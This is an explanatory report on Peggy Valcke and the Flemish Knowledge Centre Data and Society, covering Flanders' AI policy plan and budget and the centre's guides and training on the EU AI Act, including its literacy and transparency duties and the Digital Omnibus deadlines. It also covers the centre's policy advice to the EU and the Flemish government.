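# Peggy Valcke, the Flemish Knowledge Centre Data and Society, and Belgian AI policy

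## How the Knowledge Centre is set up and what Valcke did there

The Knowledge Centre Data and Society (Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij) is a publicly funded centre of expertise in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium. Its staff study the legal, ethical and social questions that artificial intelligence and data applications raise, and help companies and policymakers deal with them. The centre dates from 2019 and is a partnership of three university research groups: CiTiP, the Centre for IT & IP Law at KU Leuven; imec-SMIT at Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB); and imec-MICT at Ghent University. Peggy Valcke, professor of law and technology at KU Leuven, is a former co-director.

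Valcke came to AI from media law. She has worked at CiTiP and its predecessors since 1996, and wrote her doctorate on pluralism in digital media, according to *Peggy Valcke*, an early biography from the European University Institute in Florence. *Composition of the Council*, from Belgium's federal telecom regulator BIPT, says she later opened research lines at KU Leuven on media platforms, cybersecurity, privacy, AI and data markets. She also worked in regulation, as an assessor of the Belgian Competition Authority (2008-2022) and a member of the Flemish Media Regulator's general chamber (2008-2023). Her publications on researchportal.be include *AI4People*, an ethical framework for AI that she and other scholars published in 2018. She has represented Belgium in the Council of Europe's work on an AI treaty since 2019, and joined BIPT's board in January 2024.

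### A Flemish plan in a federal country

Belgium's constitution leaves most economic policy and much research funding to the regions, and education to the language communities. Flanders has merged its regional and community institutions, so one Flemish government can fund university research, company subsidies and training. Telecom regulation stayed federal. The Brussels region also has an AI strategy, *Strategie rond artificiële intelligentie 2024-2029* (2025), from its research funder, Innoviris. It includes innovation vouchers and a call for projects on generative AI.

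The division of powers explains why Flanders could write its own plan, but its reasons for doing so were mostly economic. In 2018 the Flemish Department of Economy, Science and Innovation (EWI) commissioned a comparison with other countries from the consultancy PwC, and that July it gathered 130 people from government, universities and business to discuss the results. The cabinet note that followed, the Vlaamse Regering's *Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie* (2019), relies on a McKinsey comparison of 41 countries. McKinsey placed Belgium in the group with a strong starting position, behind the United States and China, but ranked it in the middle on many indicators. Philippe Muyters, then innovation minister, admitted that Flanders had neither the scale nor the public budgets of those two countries. He argued that it could still make a difference if it specialised, The Brussels Times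 reported in *Flanders launches action plan on artificial intelligence*.

The plan included ethics partly as a European selling point. On its website, Departement EWI contrasts the EU's "human centric" AI with a market-driven American model and a state-directed Chinese one. In the cabinet note, ministers also complained that ethical debates tend to dwell on possible harms and miss the opportunities. They wanted the debate to happen while engineers are still designing a system, to avoid cases like Amazon's recruitment tool, which produced discriminatory results. The centre itself grew out of a programme to get more companies to use AI.

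The government approved the plan on 22 March 2019, according to Departement EWI's *Plan van aanpak voor de in 2023 geplande evaluaties* (2022). The department's website gives the date as May 2019, but the cabinet note's file number contains the March date. The budget is €32 million a year, divided into three parts.

Research gets €12 million. Imec, the Flemish research institute for nano- and digital technology, coordinates a programme involving the five Flemish universities and four strategic research centres. They work on decision support, AI that runs on small devices with little energy, autonomous systems that cooperate with each other, and systems that communicate naturally with people.

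The largest share, €15 million, is for the use of AI in companies. VLAIO, the Flemish agency for innovation and entrepreneurship, distributes this money through its existing subsidy schemes. According to the OECD's *Flemish Policy Plan AI* (2025), the government earmarked extra funds for AI proposals within those schemes and added no special evaluation criteria.

The last €5 million pays for awareness, training and ethics. The three amounts are rounded from €12.185 million, €15 million and €4.815 million in the cabinet note. Those add up to €32 million, although the same note puts the total provision at €30 million.

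Within the third part, the government set aside €750,000 for a "Kenniscentrum Ethiek", a knowledge centre for ethics. The proposed centre was to follow international developments in the ethical handling of AI, in industries from biotechnology to food, and to give expert advice when policy questions came up in Flanders. Digital skills received more, with €1 million each for secondary schools, for students and doctoral researchers, and for people already at work. The government also set aside €150,000 for an open online course intended to give 100,000 Flemings a basic knowledge of AI within three years.

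This proposal almost certainly became the Knowledge Centre Data and Society. The centre belongs to the same part of the plan, and Departement EWI (2023) allocates it exactly €750,000 in its budget overview for 2023. The new name fits the cabinet note's description of the third part, which already covered law, democracy and socio-economic effects as well as ethics.

### Three research groups and a small grant

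The centre's €750,000 is a little over 2% of the plan's annual budget. The department's overview lists it among thirteen knowledge institutions that share €52 million. It ranks just below the Orpheus Institute, a centre for artistic research in music in Ghent, which receives €762,000. If the 2019 and 2023 amounts cover the same costs, inflation reduced the grant's real value between those years. The research programme did receive an increase to help cover rising staff costs, according to *De evaluatie van het Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie* (van der Graaf, Scholten and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation by the consultancy Technopolis for the department.

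Ministers had also decided that the plan would create no new legal structures, which is probably why the centre joins three existing groups and its staff hold their posts at the universities. Hilde Crevits, who had succeeded Muyters as innovation minister, opened it on the VUB campus. The trade magazine Computable reported that she expected ethical frameworks to widen public support for digitalisation and AI, and to help Flanders, Belgium and Europe stand out against the great powers.

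At least two of the partners divide the work by discipline. CiTiP is the legal partner. Imec-SMIT, a social-science group with more than a hundred researchers, houses the centre and does much of its practical work on ethics and communication. (The prefix "imec" marks a university group's tie to the institute that coordinates the plan's research part.) Two staff profiles illustrate that work. According to imec-SMIT's *Willemien Laenens*, Laenens concentrates on "ethics in practice", which means building ethical reflection into the design and use of a system. Imec-SMIT's *Jonne van Belle* describes an industrial design engineer who develops ethical tools and studies the effects of technology on the shop floor. Imec-MICT is also a social-science group, but its specific share of the work is less clear.

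Sources differ slightly on whom the centre serves. The Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *Vacature jobstudent*, a job advertisement from the summer of 2026, lists business and policymakers as the target groups, then adds civil society and citizens a few lines later. The OECD's *Knowledge Centre for Data and Society* (2025) includes regulators. Companies and policymakers seem to be the core audience, while citizens take part mainly through amai!, a public participation programme on AI that the centre helps to run.

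The centre's team is too small to advise every company in Flanders individually, so the founders chose to work through umbrella organisations. According to VUB's technology transfer pages, the centre supplies these organisations with knowledge, guidelines and courses for trainers, and counts on them to pass the material on through their own channels. This requires few staff, but it makes the centre dependent on how much the organisations do with what they receive.

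A 2021 survey commissioned by the Flemish government showed there was a demand. According to Departement EWI's summary, a quarter of Flemish companies used AI, and the main obstacle for the rest was a lack of knowledge about legislation and ethics as well as technology.

EWI funds the centre, which is overseen by its own steering group. A larger steering group above that one oversees the whole AI plan. Van der Graaf and colleagues found largely the same parties in both groups and called the arrangement inefficient. They were more critical of the distance between the plan's three parts, each of which had its own funding and goals. Contact between the third part and the company programme appeared limited, which is awkward because companies are among the centre's main users. The centre sets out its activities in a yearly plan that follows changes in society and policy, according to *Sultan Erdogan*,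 a page about a member of the centre's staff on the website of CPDP, a privacy and data protection conference.

The same evaluators recommended continuing the AI plan after 2023, with measurable goals for each part, and the government has since renewed it. The changes they describe for 2024-2028 concern the research programme. It gained new use cases, an agricultural and food research institute joined the consortium, and "Responsible AI" became a theme in all the research, which brought some of the centre's subject matter into the largest scientific part of the plan. It is unclear how the renewal affected the centre's own grant and assignment, but the same three groups were still running the centre in 2026.

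### Valcke's co-directorship

The main evidence for Valcke's post is one undated sentence in her BIPT biography: "Until recently she also was co-director of the Flemish Knowledge Centre Data & Society." She cannot have started before 2019, when the centre began, but she may have been there from the beginning. As for when she left, the page also mentions appointments of January 2024, so BIPT wrote or updated it after she had joined the regulator.

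Her move to BIPT is the most likely reason she left the centre, since its Council members work full time, but this is an inference. The same biography still lists her on CiTiP's board of directors, so the new job did not end all her university roles, and she could have left the centre somewhat before or after January 2024.

Valcke's post at CiTiP is also easy to confuse with her post at the Knowledge Centre. *Prof. P. Valcke*, from the Amsterdam Institute for Information Law (IViR), introduces her as co-director of CiTiP, her research group in Leuven and one of the Knowledge Centre's three partners. That title doesn't show when she helped to direct the Knowledge Centre.

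The word "co-director" implies at least one colleague, but it is unclear who shared the post with Valcke or who holds it now. One director from each of the three partner groups would be a natural arrangement, but this is a guess. *Pieter Balon*, a page from the Brussels AI institute FARI that misspells Pieter Ballon's name in its heading, counts the centre among imec-SMIT's knowledge centres. Ballon directs imec-SMIT, but this does not establish that he also directed the centre.

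Daily operations, which imec-SMIT staff have run, are better documented. imec-SMIT's *Pieter Duysburgh* lists Duysburgh, a sociologist and journalist by training, as operational lead, responsible for managing the centre and several of its projects. Rob Heyman, a senior researcher in the same group, is a coordinator according to both FARI's *Rob Heyman* and a VUB event page. The profiles are undated and do not show whether both men still have these roles or how they divide the work.

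The department and the steering group oversaw the money and the general course, and the operational lead managed the projects. That probably left the co-directors to choose priorities and answer for the quality of what their own groups contributed, which in Valcke's case would mean the legal work, though no job description confirms this. She can hardly have run the centre from day to day, since she was also vice dean for research at the Leuven law faculty from 2020 and a personal adviser to a vice-president of the European Commission in 2022 and 2023, on top of the treaty work.

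Valcke's biography does not link her personally to any particular report, tool or decision at the centre. Work that its staff published during her term therefore shows what the centre did while she was one of its leaders, but it counts as her own contribution only where her name is on it.

### The AI Act

The centre's early years coincided with the making of the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. EU legislators signed it on 13 June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. According to VLEVA's *Webinar 'Digitale Agenda van de EU'* (2025), the Act bans uses with an unacceptable risk, imposes strict requirements such as human oversight on high-risk systems, requires transparency where the risk is limited, and adds no rules for the rest. Article 4 concerns AI literacy, meaning the skills and understanding of people who work with AI systems. In 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved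 several of the Act's deadlines, and that August the centre published a revised timeline for organisations in its *brAInfood* series.

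## How the centre turns law and ethics into tools and training

Much of the centre's practical work starts with a new law. According to CPDP, its staff follow Flemish, Belgian and European legislation and turn it into guidance, tools and workshops. Other work starts with questions from practice. For example, experts and AI trainers supplied ideas for a set of cards on generative AI. The centre also worked with UNESCO's AI ethics team and the Flemish government's digital agency on a shared approach to AI within that government, which the centre describes in *Geef je AI-principes een ruggengraat*.

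Staff write the guidance, often under their own names. The usual product is a short PDF in Dutch, sometimes with an English version, that anyone can download. It gives users a list of duties, a checklist or some questions for their supplier. The licence on several of these documents allows people to share them but not to distribute adapted versions. This is a drawback because the centre relies on umbrella organisations to spread its work, and a trade federation would need permission to circulate a version rewritten for its members' industry.

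Most of the products described here date from 2026, by which time Valcke had almost certainly left. The first two versions of the AI Blindspots cards and a form for assessing bias in data collection existed by 2024 and probably date from her time as co-director.

### The guide to AI literacy

Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *De verplichting van de AI Act m.b.t. AI-geletterdheid in 4 vragen* is dated 29 August 2026. It explains what the AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the AI Act means, how to comply, who supervises it and what the penalties are. Article 4 had applied since 2 February 2025, but it was rewritten by the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026). The guide prints the old and new versions of the article one after the other.

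A hypothetical Flemish firm with 40 employees uses a chatbot that answers customers and a tool that ranks job applicants, both bought from suppliers.

Under the Act, the firm is a "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, and the suppliers are "providers". Article 4 applies to both, whatever the system's risk category, as the Dutch consultancy PBLQ (2025) noted. Under the old text they had to take measures to ensure, as far as possible, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Under the new text they must take measures to support the development of that literacy, and nobody has to reach a particular level. The German learning platform AI Campus reads the amendment the same way in *EU AI Act* (2026). The change is a little smaller than the guide's summary suggests. The summary omits "as far as possible" from the old duty, and those words already made Article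 4 partly a matter of effort.

The duty also covers people who operate AI systems on the firm's behalf. The European Commission gives contractors as an example, so a freelance recruiter who uses the ranking tool would count. Customers and job applicants don't need training, but the firm should consider them when deciding what its staff ought to know, since a bad ranking can keep someone from getting a job.

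How to comply is the hardest of the four questions, and the centre's staff admit in their introduction that it has no single answer. The EU's AI Office agrees, according to CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, and expects organisations to fit their training to the systems they use and their employees' roles. *Building AI literacy* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), offers a more concrete procedure with four steps: identification, goal setting, implementation and evaluation.

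Our firm could begin by listing its two systems and asking employees which other AI tools they use. Customer-service staff would then learn that a chatbot can give confident but false answers, and when to take over a conversation. HR staff would learn what the ranking is based on and when not to follow it. Some months later, the firm could check whether the training still fits the tools. It doesn't have to test anyone, because Article 4 doesn't require it to measure employees' knowledge. The centre has a separate publication for organisations that want to do so, as well as a literacy checklist and a roadmap.

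The ranking tool requires more of HR than the chatbot does of customer service. Recruitment tools of this kind count as high-risk, and Article 26(2) obliges deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence. The centre's staff stress in the guide that the Omnibus left this duty intact. Writing on the blog EU Law Analysis before the amendment, Cabral (2025) explained that overseers need specialised knowledge of the system they oversee, whereas a broader understanding is enough for the general literacy expected of other staff. At least one HR employee will therefore need training on this tool.

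The guide's summary of the Omnibus omits the start date of that oversight duty, which matters to the firm's planning. The Omnibus moved the obligations for this category of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Readers of the guide therefore also need the centre's AI Act timeline.

In *AI Literacy* (2025), DLA Piper expected national market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems against the Act and enforce it, to supervise Article 4 from 2 August 2026. That was before the Omnibus amended the duty, but the duty still needs a supervisor. The centre provides expertise and is not a regulator, so following its guide does not mean the firm's training plan is officially approved.

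PBLQ, also writing before the Omnibus, expected penalties to depend on how serious the breach was, and to be heavier where a lack of training had led to an incident. The centre's staff take a milder view in their guide. They call the amended duty an *inspanningsverbintenis*, or obligation of means, which means an organisation has to make a reasonable effort but doesn't have to achieve a set result. They add that the emphasis is more on support from the Commission and the member states than on penalties. A&O Shearman also calls it an obligation of means, rather than a purely voluntary one. A firm that did nothing would be in breach, but one whose trained employee made a mistake probably would not be, at least under Article 4, and a short record of the training would help it show that it had made a reasonable effort.

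The literacy guide does not cover what the firm has to tell its customers about the chatbot. The centre addresses this in another guide, *AI Act transparantievereisten* (2026), by Sabra Ibnouthen and Sultan Erdogan, which deals with Article 50 of the AI Act. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, with a transition period until 2 December for certain older systems.

At three checkpoints, users establish whether the system falls under the Act, which transparency duties apply to them, and whether their information meets the general conditions. For each duty, they also check for exceptions and find out what they have to do in practice. The provider must make clear that a customer is talking to a machine, so our firm can leave most of that duty to its supplier. However, Ibnouthen and Erdogan point out that an organisation can be both provider and deployer of the same system. Our firm could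 be both if it had a chatbot built to order and ran it under its own name.

### AI Blindspots

The centre's lawyers can explain the text of Article 4. Ethical risks are often harder to list in advance, so for these the centre uses cards that a project team discusses.

Ania Calderon, Dan Taber, Hong Qu and Jeff Wen developed the original cards in a programme of the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's research centre on the internet and society, and published them as *AI Blindspot* (2019). They use "blind spot" to mean something a team overlooks in its work that can have harmful consequences, whether the cause is unconscious bias or inequality in society. They released the cards under a licence that lets others adapt them. The Flemish centre's AI Blindspots set shares the name and almost certainly derives from theirs. *RAI Guidelines* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2023) cites versions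 1.0 and 2.0 of the Flemish set.

MIT Media Lab's *A discovery process for spotting unconscious biases and structural inequalities* presents eleven of the original cards, plus a blank one for any other risks the team thinks of. The cards cover four stages of a project. Our firm could use them before renewing the contract for its ranking tool.

1. In the planning stage, the team discusses why it wants the technology, whose data went into it, how people could abuse it and what happens to personal information. A firm that fills five vacancies a year may decide at this point that it does not need a ranking tool.
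2. The cards for the building stage cover the measure of success, the explanation of results and "discrimination by proxy". A proxy is a variable that stands in for a characteristic the system does not record. A postcode can reveal something about an applicant's origin, for example, and a gap in a CV may point to parental leave.
3. For deployment, the team considers whether the system still works when circumstances change, and how people can challenge a decision. The firm might let rejected applicants request a review by a person.
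4. Monitoring involves independent oversight and consultation with the people affected.

Our firm didn't build its tool and cannot change the training data, so like any buyer it will mainly use the building-stage cards to find questions for the supplier. The team ends up with a list of risks rather than a score or verdict. If the discussion went well, the team has also agreed who will deal with each risk.

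The centre has since made a card set for generative AI, GenAI Blind Spots. Its release date is unclear, but staff were using it by October 2026 and it probably appeared after Valcke had left. According to VUB, the centre drew on expert workshops, input from professionals involved in AI training, and scientific literature. Each card has a central question, a short explanation, an example and questions for reflection. The cards cover the development of AI applications, their use within organisations, the consequences of their output, and wider effects on organisations and society. One theme is "shadow use", where employees use AI tools without their employer's knowledge. In our firm, an HR employee might paste CVs into a public chatbot to save time. The set is available in Dutch and English, as a free download or as printed cards for €10.

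Constantinides and colleagues object that card decks and checklists are rarely grounded in current regulation and quickly become outdated. They cite the successive versions of AI Blindspots as an example of the second problem, but new versions also show that somebody maintains the deck, which weakens the example. The objection about regulation is stronger. The original blind spots are ethical themes without references to articles of law, so a team could discuss all eleven and still miss a legal duty. The centre covers the law in separate guides, which help only if the team uses them alongside the deck.

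The Brussels institute FARI also uses a version of the method. Its *AI Blindspots* describes a 90-minute workshop for non-technical staff, which FARI gives on request in English, French or Dutch. FARI traces the workshop to research at MIT, and it is unclear whether participants use the centre's cards.

### Courses, the Flanders AI Forum and amai!

The centre also teaches people to use its tools. It scheduled a three-day in-person course in Dutch, "Verantwoorde AI in de praktijk" (responsible AI in practice), for November 2026. Participants follow one fictional or real case through an AI project from start to finish and apply tools and step-by-step plans to the ethical and legal choices at each stage. The course is for professionals who share responsibility for how their organisation or a client uses AI.

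KU Leuven's continuing education centre offers a course in English with nearly the same name, "Responsible AI in Practice", in which the Knowledge Centre is also involved. It combines self-paced online study with four shorter meetings, some in person. According to Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *Twee opleidingen over verantwoorde AI in de praktijk in het najaar* (2026), the Dutch course concentrates on a single project, while the English one deals with the whole organisation. For our firm, the Dutch course would suit someone who has to introduce the ranking tool, if the firm can spare them for three days.

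Events reach people who have less time. The Flanders AI Forum took place in Mechelen on 20 October 2026, and the centre published its account, *Terugblik Flanders AI Forum 2026*, on 2 December. The centre's staff had an information stand and led three sessions. One was about involving employees and customers in AI projects, and introduced GenAI Blind Spots and a tool for collecting employees' ideas. Another, for companies unsure whether the AI Act applied to them, explained which deadlines the Omnibus had moved and provided a checklist of first steps. The third, given with the training organisation VAIA, was about AI literacy. The speakers argued that a uniform course rarely works, since different jobs call for different knowledge. The slides of all three sessions are free to download.

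Citizens can learn about AI through amai!, named after a Flemish exclamation of surprise, which also brings them together with experts and developers working on new applications. In the summer of 2026 the centre advertised for a student to help at citizens' panels and public events, including a technology festival and a national science day, and to turn participants' comments into reports.

amai! also has money for developers. Its "Impactbooster" pays up to €30,000 to an AI project that already has a Flemish subsidy and wants to involve citizens. The programme selects at most five projects a year, so it can award no more than €150,000 annually. Under the rules that amai! sets, citizens must have a demonstrable influence on the project. They could help to formulate research questions, label data, test a prototype or set limits on how people may use the system. Publicity alone does not qualify.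 Staff of the centre and of Scivil, a citizen science organisation, assess the applications. The reviewers may not otherwise be involved in the Impactbooster, a sensible precaution given that the centre helps to run amai!.

### Evidence of use and effect

There is little evidence of how many people use these tools, and no study appears to have measured whether they change what organisations do. The centre's pages on the guides, the course and the Forum sessions give no figures for downloads, enrolment or attendance. The limits on the Impactbooster are budget rules and do not measure its results.

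There is some evidence that researchers know the centre's tools. *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (2024) lists the centre's form for assessing bias in data collection among about sixty toolkits from around the world, but this doesn't show that companies use the form. Even tests of competing tools are small. Constantinides and colleagues evaluated their own guidelines with 14 employees of one large technology company and relied on their answers in interviews.

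Demand for guidance is easier to establish. In *AI-geletterdheid* (September 2026), Nathan Pelgrims of the centre cites AI Barometer figures showing that 58.8% of Flemish companies used AI in 2025. The government's 2021 survey put the share at a quarter, though the two may have counted differently. Many companies still report that they lack knowledge and are unsure how to use AI safely and within the rules. This evidence cannot show whether the centre's guides have helped.

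Dutch experience gives some reason for caution. The research organisation TNO (2024) reviewed a wide range of Dutch and European aids for responsible AI and considered them valuable, but found that organisations still struggled to develop AI responsibly in practice. Gemeente.nu, a news site for Dutch municipalities, reported in *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) that the national framework for government algorithms was often unknown to its intended users and too complex. Both findings concern other tools in another country. The centre's short documents may avoid the complexity, but companies still have to hear about them. The centre could learn more by measuring participants' AI literacy with its own method before and after a course, and again some months later.

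### General guidance and legal advice

The centre describes its six-step tool on the AI Act as a way to make a first analysis, and that description fits most of its legal products. Our firm can learn from them that recruitment is a high-risk area and that its HR staff need training, but not whether the contract gives it enough information to oversee the ranking tool, whether its own changes to the software have made it a provider, or how strong a rejected applicant's discrimination claim would be. The answers depend on documents and facts specific to the case, which a general guide cannot cover, and partly on data protection and employment law.

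A lawyer can examine those facts and is responsible for the advice, but a firm with 40 employees will not want to pay one to explain what "deployer" means. The firm can reasonably use the free guides to list its systems and plan its training, and save its legal budget for advice on the ranking tool.

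## How the centre monitors policy and advises governments

To write such guides, the centre's staff need to know what legislators are planning. According to CPDP, they also track public attitudes to AI and contribute to legal frameworks. The centre therefore tells Flemish organisations what lawmakers are doing, and sometimes tells lawmakers about the problems those organisations run into.

### The policy monitor and the AI Act timeline

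The policy monitor has to cover three levels of government because one AI project, such as the firm's ranking tool, can fall under all of them. The EU wrote the AI Act, and the federal economy ministry was coordinating its implementation in Belgium when the OECD published *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. If the firm wants a subsidy for the tool, it applies to a Flemish agency.

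The Digital Omnibus shows why companies need someone to monitor policy changes. The European Commission's proposal, *Voorstel voor een Verordening van het Europees Parlement en de Raad* (2025), reached the Council of the EU on 20 November 2025. The final law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. In the eight months between, companies were preparing for a deadline that might well change. The centre published its revised timeline on 26 August.

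| Rules | Date in the 2024 Act | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on unacceptable uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but the duty is lighter |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, with a transition until 2 December 2026 for certain older systems |
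| Ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The old dates come from Article 113 of the 2024 Act. The law firm Orrick gives the same new date of December 2027 as the centre, and Houthoff's *AI Act* (2026) confirms that the transparency duties started on time. Companies with Annex III systems got sixteen more months to comply, and makers of Annex I products got another year.

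The Omnibus also changed the substance of several rules, and Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij lists these changes next to the timeline. One change concerns testing for discrimination. A company that wants to know whether its ranking tool disadvantages applicants of a certain ethnic origin may need data on their origin, which privacy law protects as a special category. Providers and deployers of any AI system, not only high-risk ones, may now process such data to detect and reduce bias. They may do so only with suitable safeguards and where strictly necessary, meaning that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough.

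A provider breaks the new ban by offering a system designed to make the forbidden images. Offering a general image generator also breaks it if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not built in reasonable measures to prevent them. Users break the ban when they use a system to make such images.

Most of the other changes reduce the burden on companies. Makers of machinery that contains AI now only have to follow their own sector's safety rules. For other Annex I products, some of the Act's requirements can lapse where sector law already protects health, safety and fundamental rights at least as well. Small mid-caps, companies just above the size limit for small and medium-sized enterprises, get some of the concessions that smaller firms already had.

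In their session on the Act at the Flanders AI Forum, the speakers from Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij argued that the new dates are no reason for companies to wait. They said that the basic obligations remain, and that companies can already work out which role they have under the Act and review their agreements with suppliers.

### The White Paper feedback of 2020

The centre's first documented opportunity to advise the EU on AI law came in February 2020, when the European Commission published a white paper on AI. A white paper is a discussion document that precedes a legislative proposal. The Commission wanted to build an "ecosystem of excellence", through measures such as support for research and skills, and an "ecosystem of trust", through rules.

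On 4 June the centre consulted a panel of experts from Flanders and wrote up the results as feedback for the Commission. AIhub's *European Commission AI white paper* (2020) reproduces the centre's summary, which has eight main remarks. It does not identify the experts or give their number. It lists the centre as the only author and does not name Valcke, so the feedback does not count as her own work, even if she was already co-director.

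The centre supported a European policy on AI and called the white paper a first step. It also agreed with the Commission's broad definition of AI, which it considered wider than that of the Commission's own expert group. Some participants found the definition too broad. The centre suggested that the definition would last longer if it dealt with the scale, actions and consequences of AI rather than with infrastructure.

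The centre's most far-reaching objection was that the Commission's approach to AI risks implied a hierarchy of rights, in which privacy and data protection received more EU-wide protection than other rights. It called this hierarchy untenable and argued that the EU should instead raise the minimum standards for equality and fundamental rights, and set specific requirements for every use of AI with a relevant impact on them.

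The centre also found that the Commission had planned more actions, and clearer ones, for the ecosystem of excellence than for the ecosystem of trust. It asked for a roadmap that would make ethics and social welfare as concrete as economic development. It also wanted the UN's Sustainable Development Goals to steer innovation from the start, whereas the white paper treated them as an additional requirement within the ecosystem of trust.

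The Commission had mainly considered the skills of students. The centre added those of employees whose work was being automated, officials who would have to check whether AI systems complied with the rules, and citizens, who needed to know their rights and how to enforce them. It also asked for clearer definitions of terms such as "human dignity", an explanation of why military AI was left out, and attention to the pandemic, which had spread widely in Europe after the white paper appeared.

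Four years later, the AI Act met some of these wishes but not others. Its definition of an AI system is fairly broad, as the panel preferred. According to act legal's *Trustworthy AI in Europe*, it centres on inference, which a system can achieve through machine learning or knowledge-based methods. But the definition describes how a system works and does not mention scale or consequences. Recital 12 also gives a different origin for the definition, which it says should closely follow the work of international organisations.

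The Commission is very unlikely to have taken Article 4, on AI literacy, directly from the Flemish feedback. The article concerns staff, as the centre had wished, but it was not in the Commission's 2021 draft. The European Parliament proposed it two years later.

The Act differs from the centre's feedback on two other points. It does not apply to systems for military, defence or national security purposes, as Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* explains. Its strictest requirements apply only to listed high-risk uses and certain products, whereas the centre proposed covering every use with a relevant impact on equality or fundamental rights. The feedback was one of many responses to a public consultation, and the similarities do not show that it influenced the Act.

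### Policy prototyping of the transparency rules

Policy prototyping tests a rule on people who would have to follow it, while a consultation collects opinions about the rule. The centre used policy prototyping for the AI Act's transparency requirements. Thomas Gils, Frederic Heymans, Wannes Ooms and Jan De Bruyne wrote up the project, without Valcke as a co-author. De Bruyne, a specialist in tort law, joined CiTiP in 2019 and worked on legal aspects of AI for the centre.

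Transparency was a suitable subject because the draft Act left much of it to companies' judgement. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) explains that Article 13 of the Commission's April 2021 text required high-risk systems to come with instructions for use that were "concise, complete, correct, and clear" and described the system's capabilities and limits. Article 52 required that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

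These sentences are harder to apply than they look. The supplier of our firm's ranking tool, for example, would have to draft instructions for an HR employee with no technical training. A complete account of how accurate the tool is for different groups of applicants might run to many pages, which would not be concise. In a prototyping exercise, the supplier writes the document, others try to use it, and the researchers record where completeness and concision conflict. Lawmakers can then change the legal text or add an explanation before companies face penalties.

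The best-known exercise of this kind on the AI Act came from Open Loop, a programme that Meta supports. Gomes de Andrade and Zarra (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describe its aim as testing approaches to regulation before they become law. According to Andrade and Zarra (2023), in *Testing the EU's AI Act's Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative*, more than 50 European companies tried out key requirements of the draft, and the programme used their experience to recommend six ways to make the Act clearer, more feasible and more effective.

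Open Loop had the advantage of size, but its sponsor was Meta, whose own products are subject to the Act, and companies that test a rule have an interest in finding it too burdensome. The centre's team worked at a publicly funded institution with no AI products to sell, which makes it easier to trust as an intermediary. The companies that took part in its workshops would still have the same interest, however.

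The instructions for use in Article 13 still have to be concise, complete, correct and clear. The rule on disclosure moved to Article 50 and became more precise. People must now receive the information in a clear and distinguishable way, no later than their first interaction with the system. A prototyping team would hope for this sort of improvement, but that does not show that the exercise led to it.

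The Dutch-led study *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* (El Ali, Puttur Venkatraj and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem. In two workshops, 16 researchers, designers and engineers analysed Article 52 by asking who, what, when, where, why and how. Article 50 now specifies when disclosure must happen, but the paper appeared in March 2024, after the EU institutions had reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023. Someone who looked only at the wording could credit the study with a change it was published too late to cause.

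After the law was final, the Commission published its *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) in May 2026. It issued the final guidelines on 20 July, less than two weeks before Article 50 took effect. They are not binding, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article with authority. Several groups had identified a need for the explanation that the guidelines provide, so it is hard to credit any one of them. A reference to the centre's report in a legislative document, or an account from a negotiator who had used it, would be much better evidence of the centre's influence.

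### A shared view of AI in the Flemish government

The centre's most recent advisory project, with UNESCO, was for the Flemish administration, which wanted to decide how to use AI responsibly in its own work. The AI expertise centre of Digitaal Vlaanderen, the government's digital agency, also took part. The Knowledge Centre published the main findings on 23 October 2026.

The work is part of a larger UNESCO project that helps Flemish public bodies adapt their AI governance and implement new digital legislation, especially the AI Act. According to the OECD's *AI-Ready Flemish Public Administration*, the project uses UNESCO's "readiness assessment" method and also covers technical infrastructure, cybersecurity and officials' skills. The EU's Technical Support Instrument, which funds reforms in member states, pays for the project.

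The centre's staff talked to experts and held three interactive workshops. They started from the Flemish government's existing principles for AI. The government wanted democratic, reliable and human-centred systems, competent employees, and careful use of data. It had also listed conditions for reliability, such as human oversight, non-discrimination, security, and the ability to contest a decision.

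The first of the six points in the resulting vision is that these principles need guidelines, procedures, clear responsibilities and monitoring to support them. Without these, an official who reads that AI must be fair doesn't know which rules to follow, who checks compliance, or what happens when a system fails. The other points call for local arrangements on a common foundation, governance that is proportionate and well timed, governance that continues over time, responsibility that grows with the AI, and a lasting place for humanity in the process. The centre argues that public bodies should meet a higher standard than companies, partly because their decisions have a large impact and they set an example.

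The route from advice to policy is much shorter here than in the European cases because the responsible agency helped write the vision. The centre contributed too, but its contribution is harder to separate from those of UNESCO and the agency, and the principles came from the government. The vision will also change little until departments act on it. Six weeks after publication, it is too early to expect new procedures, but in a year or two one could check whether departments have made someone responsible for each AI system and whether anybody monitors the results.

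### Advising the government that pays

The UNESCO project raises a difficulty because the Flemish government provides most of the centre's known funding and is also one of the organisations the centre advises. Staff who hope to have a grant renewed have a reason to criticise the government gently, even if no official asks them to.

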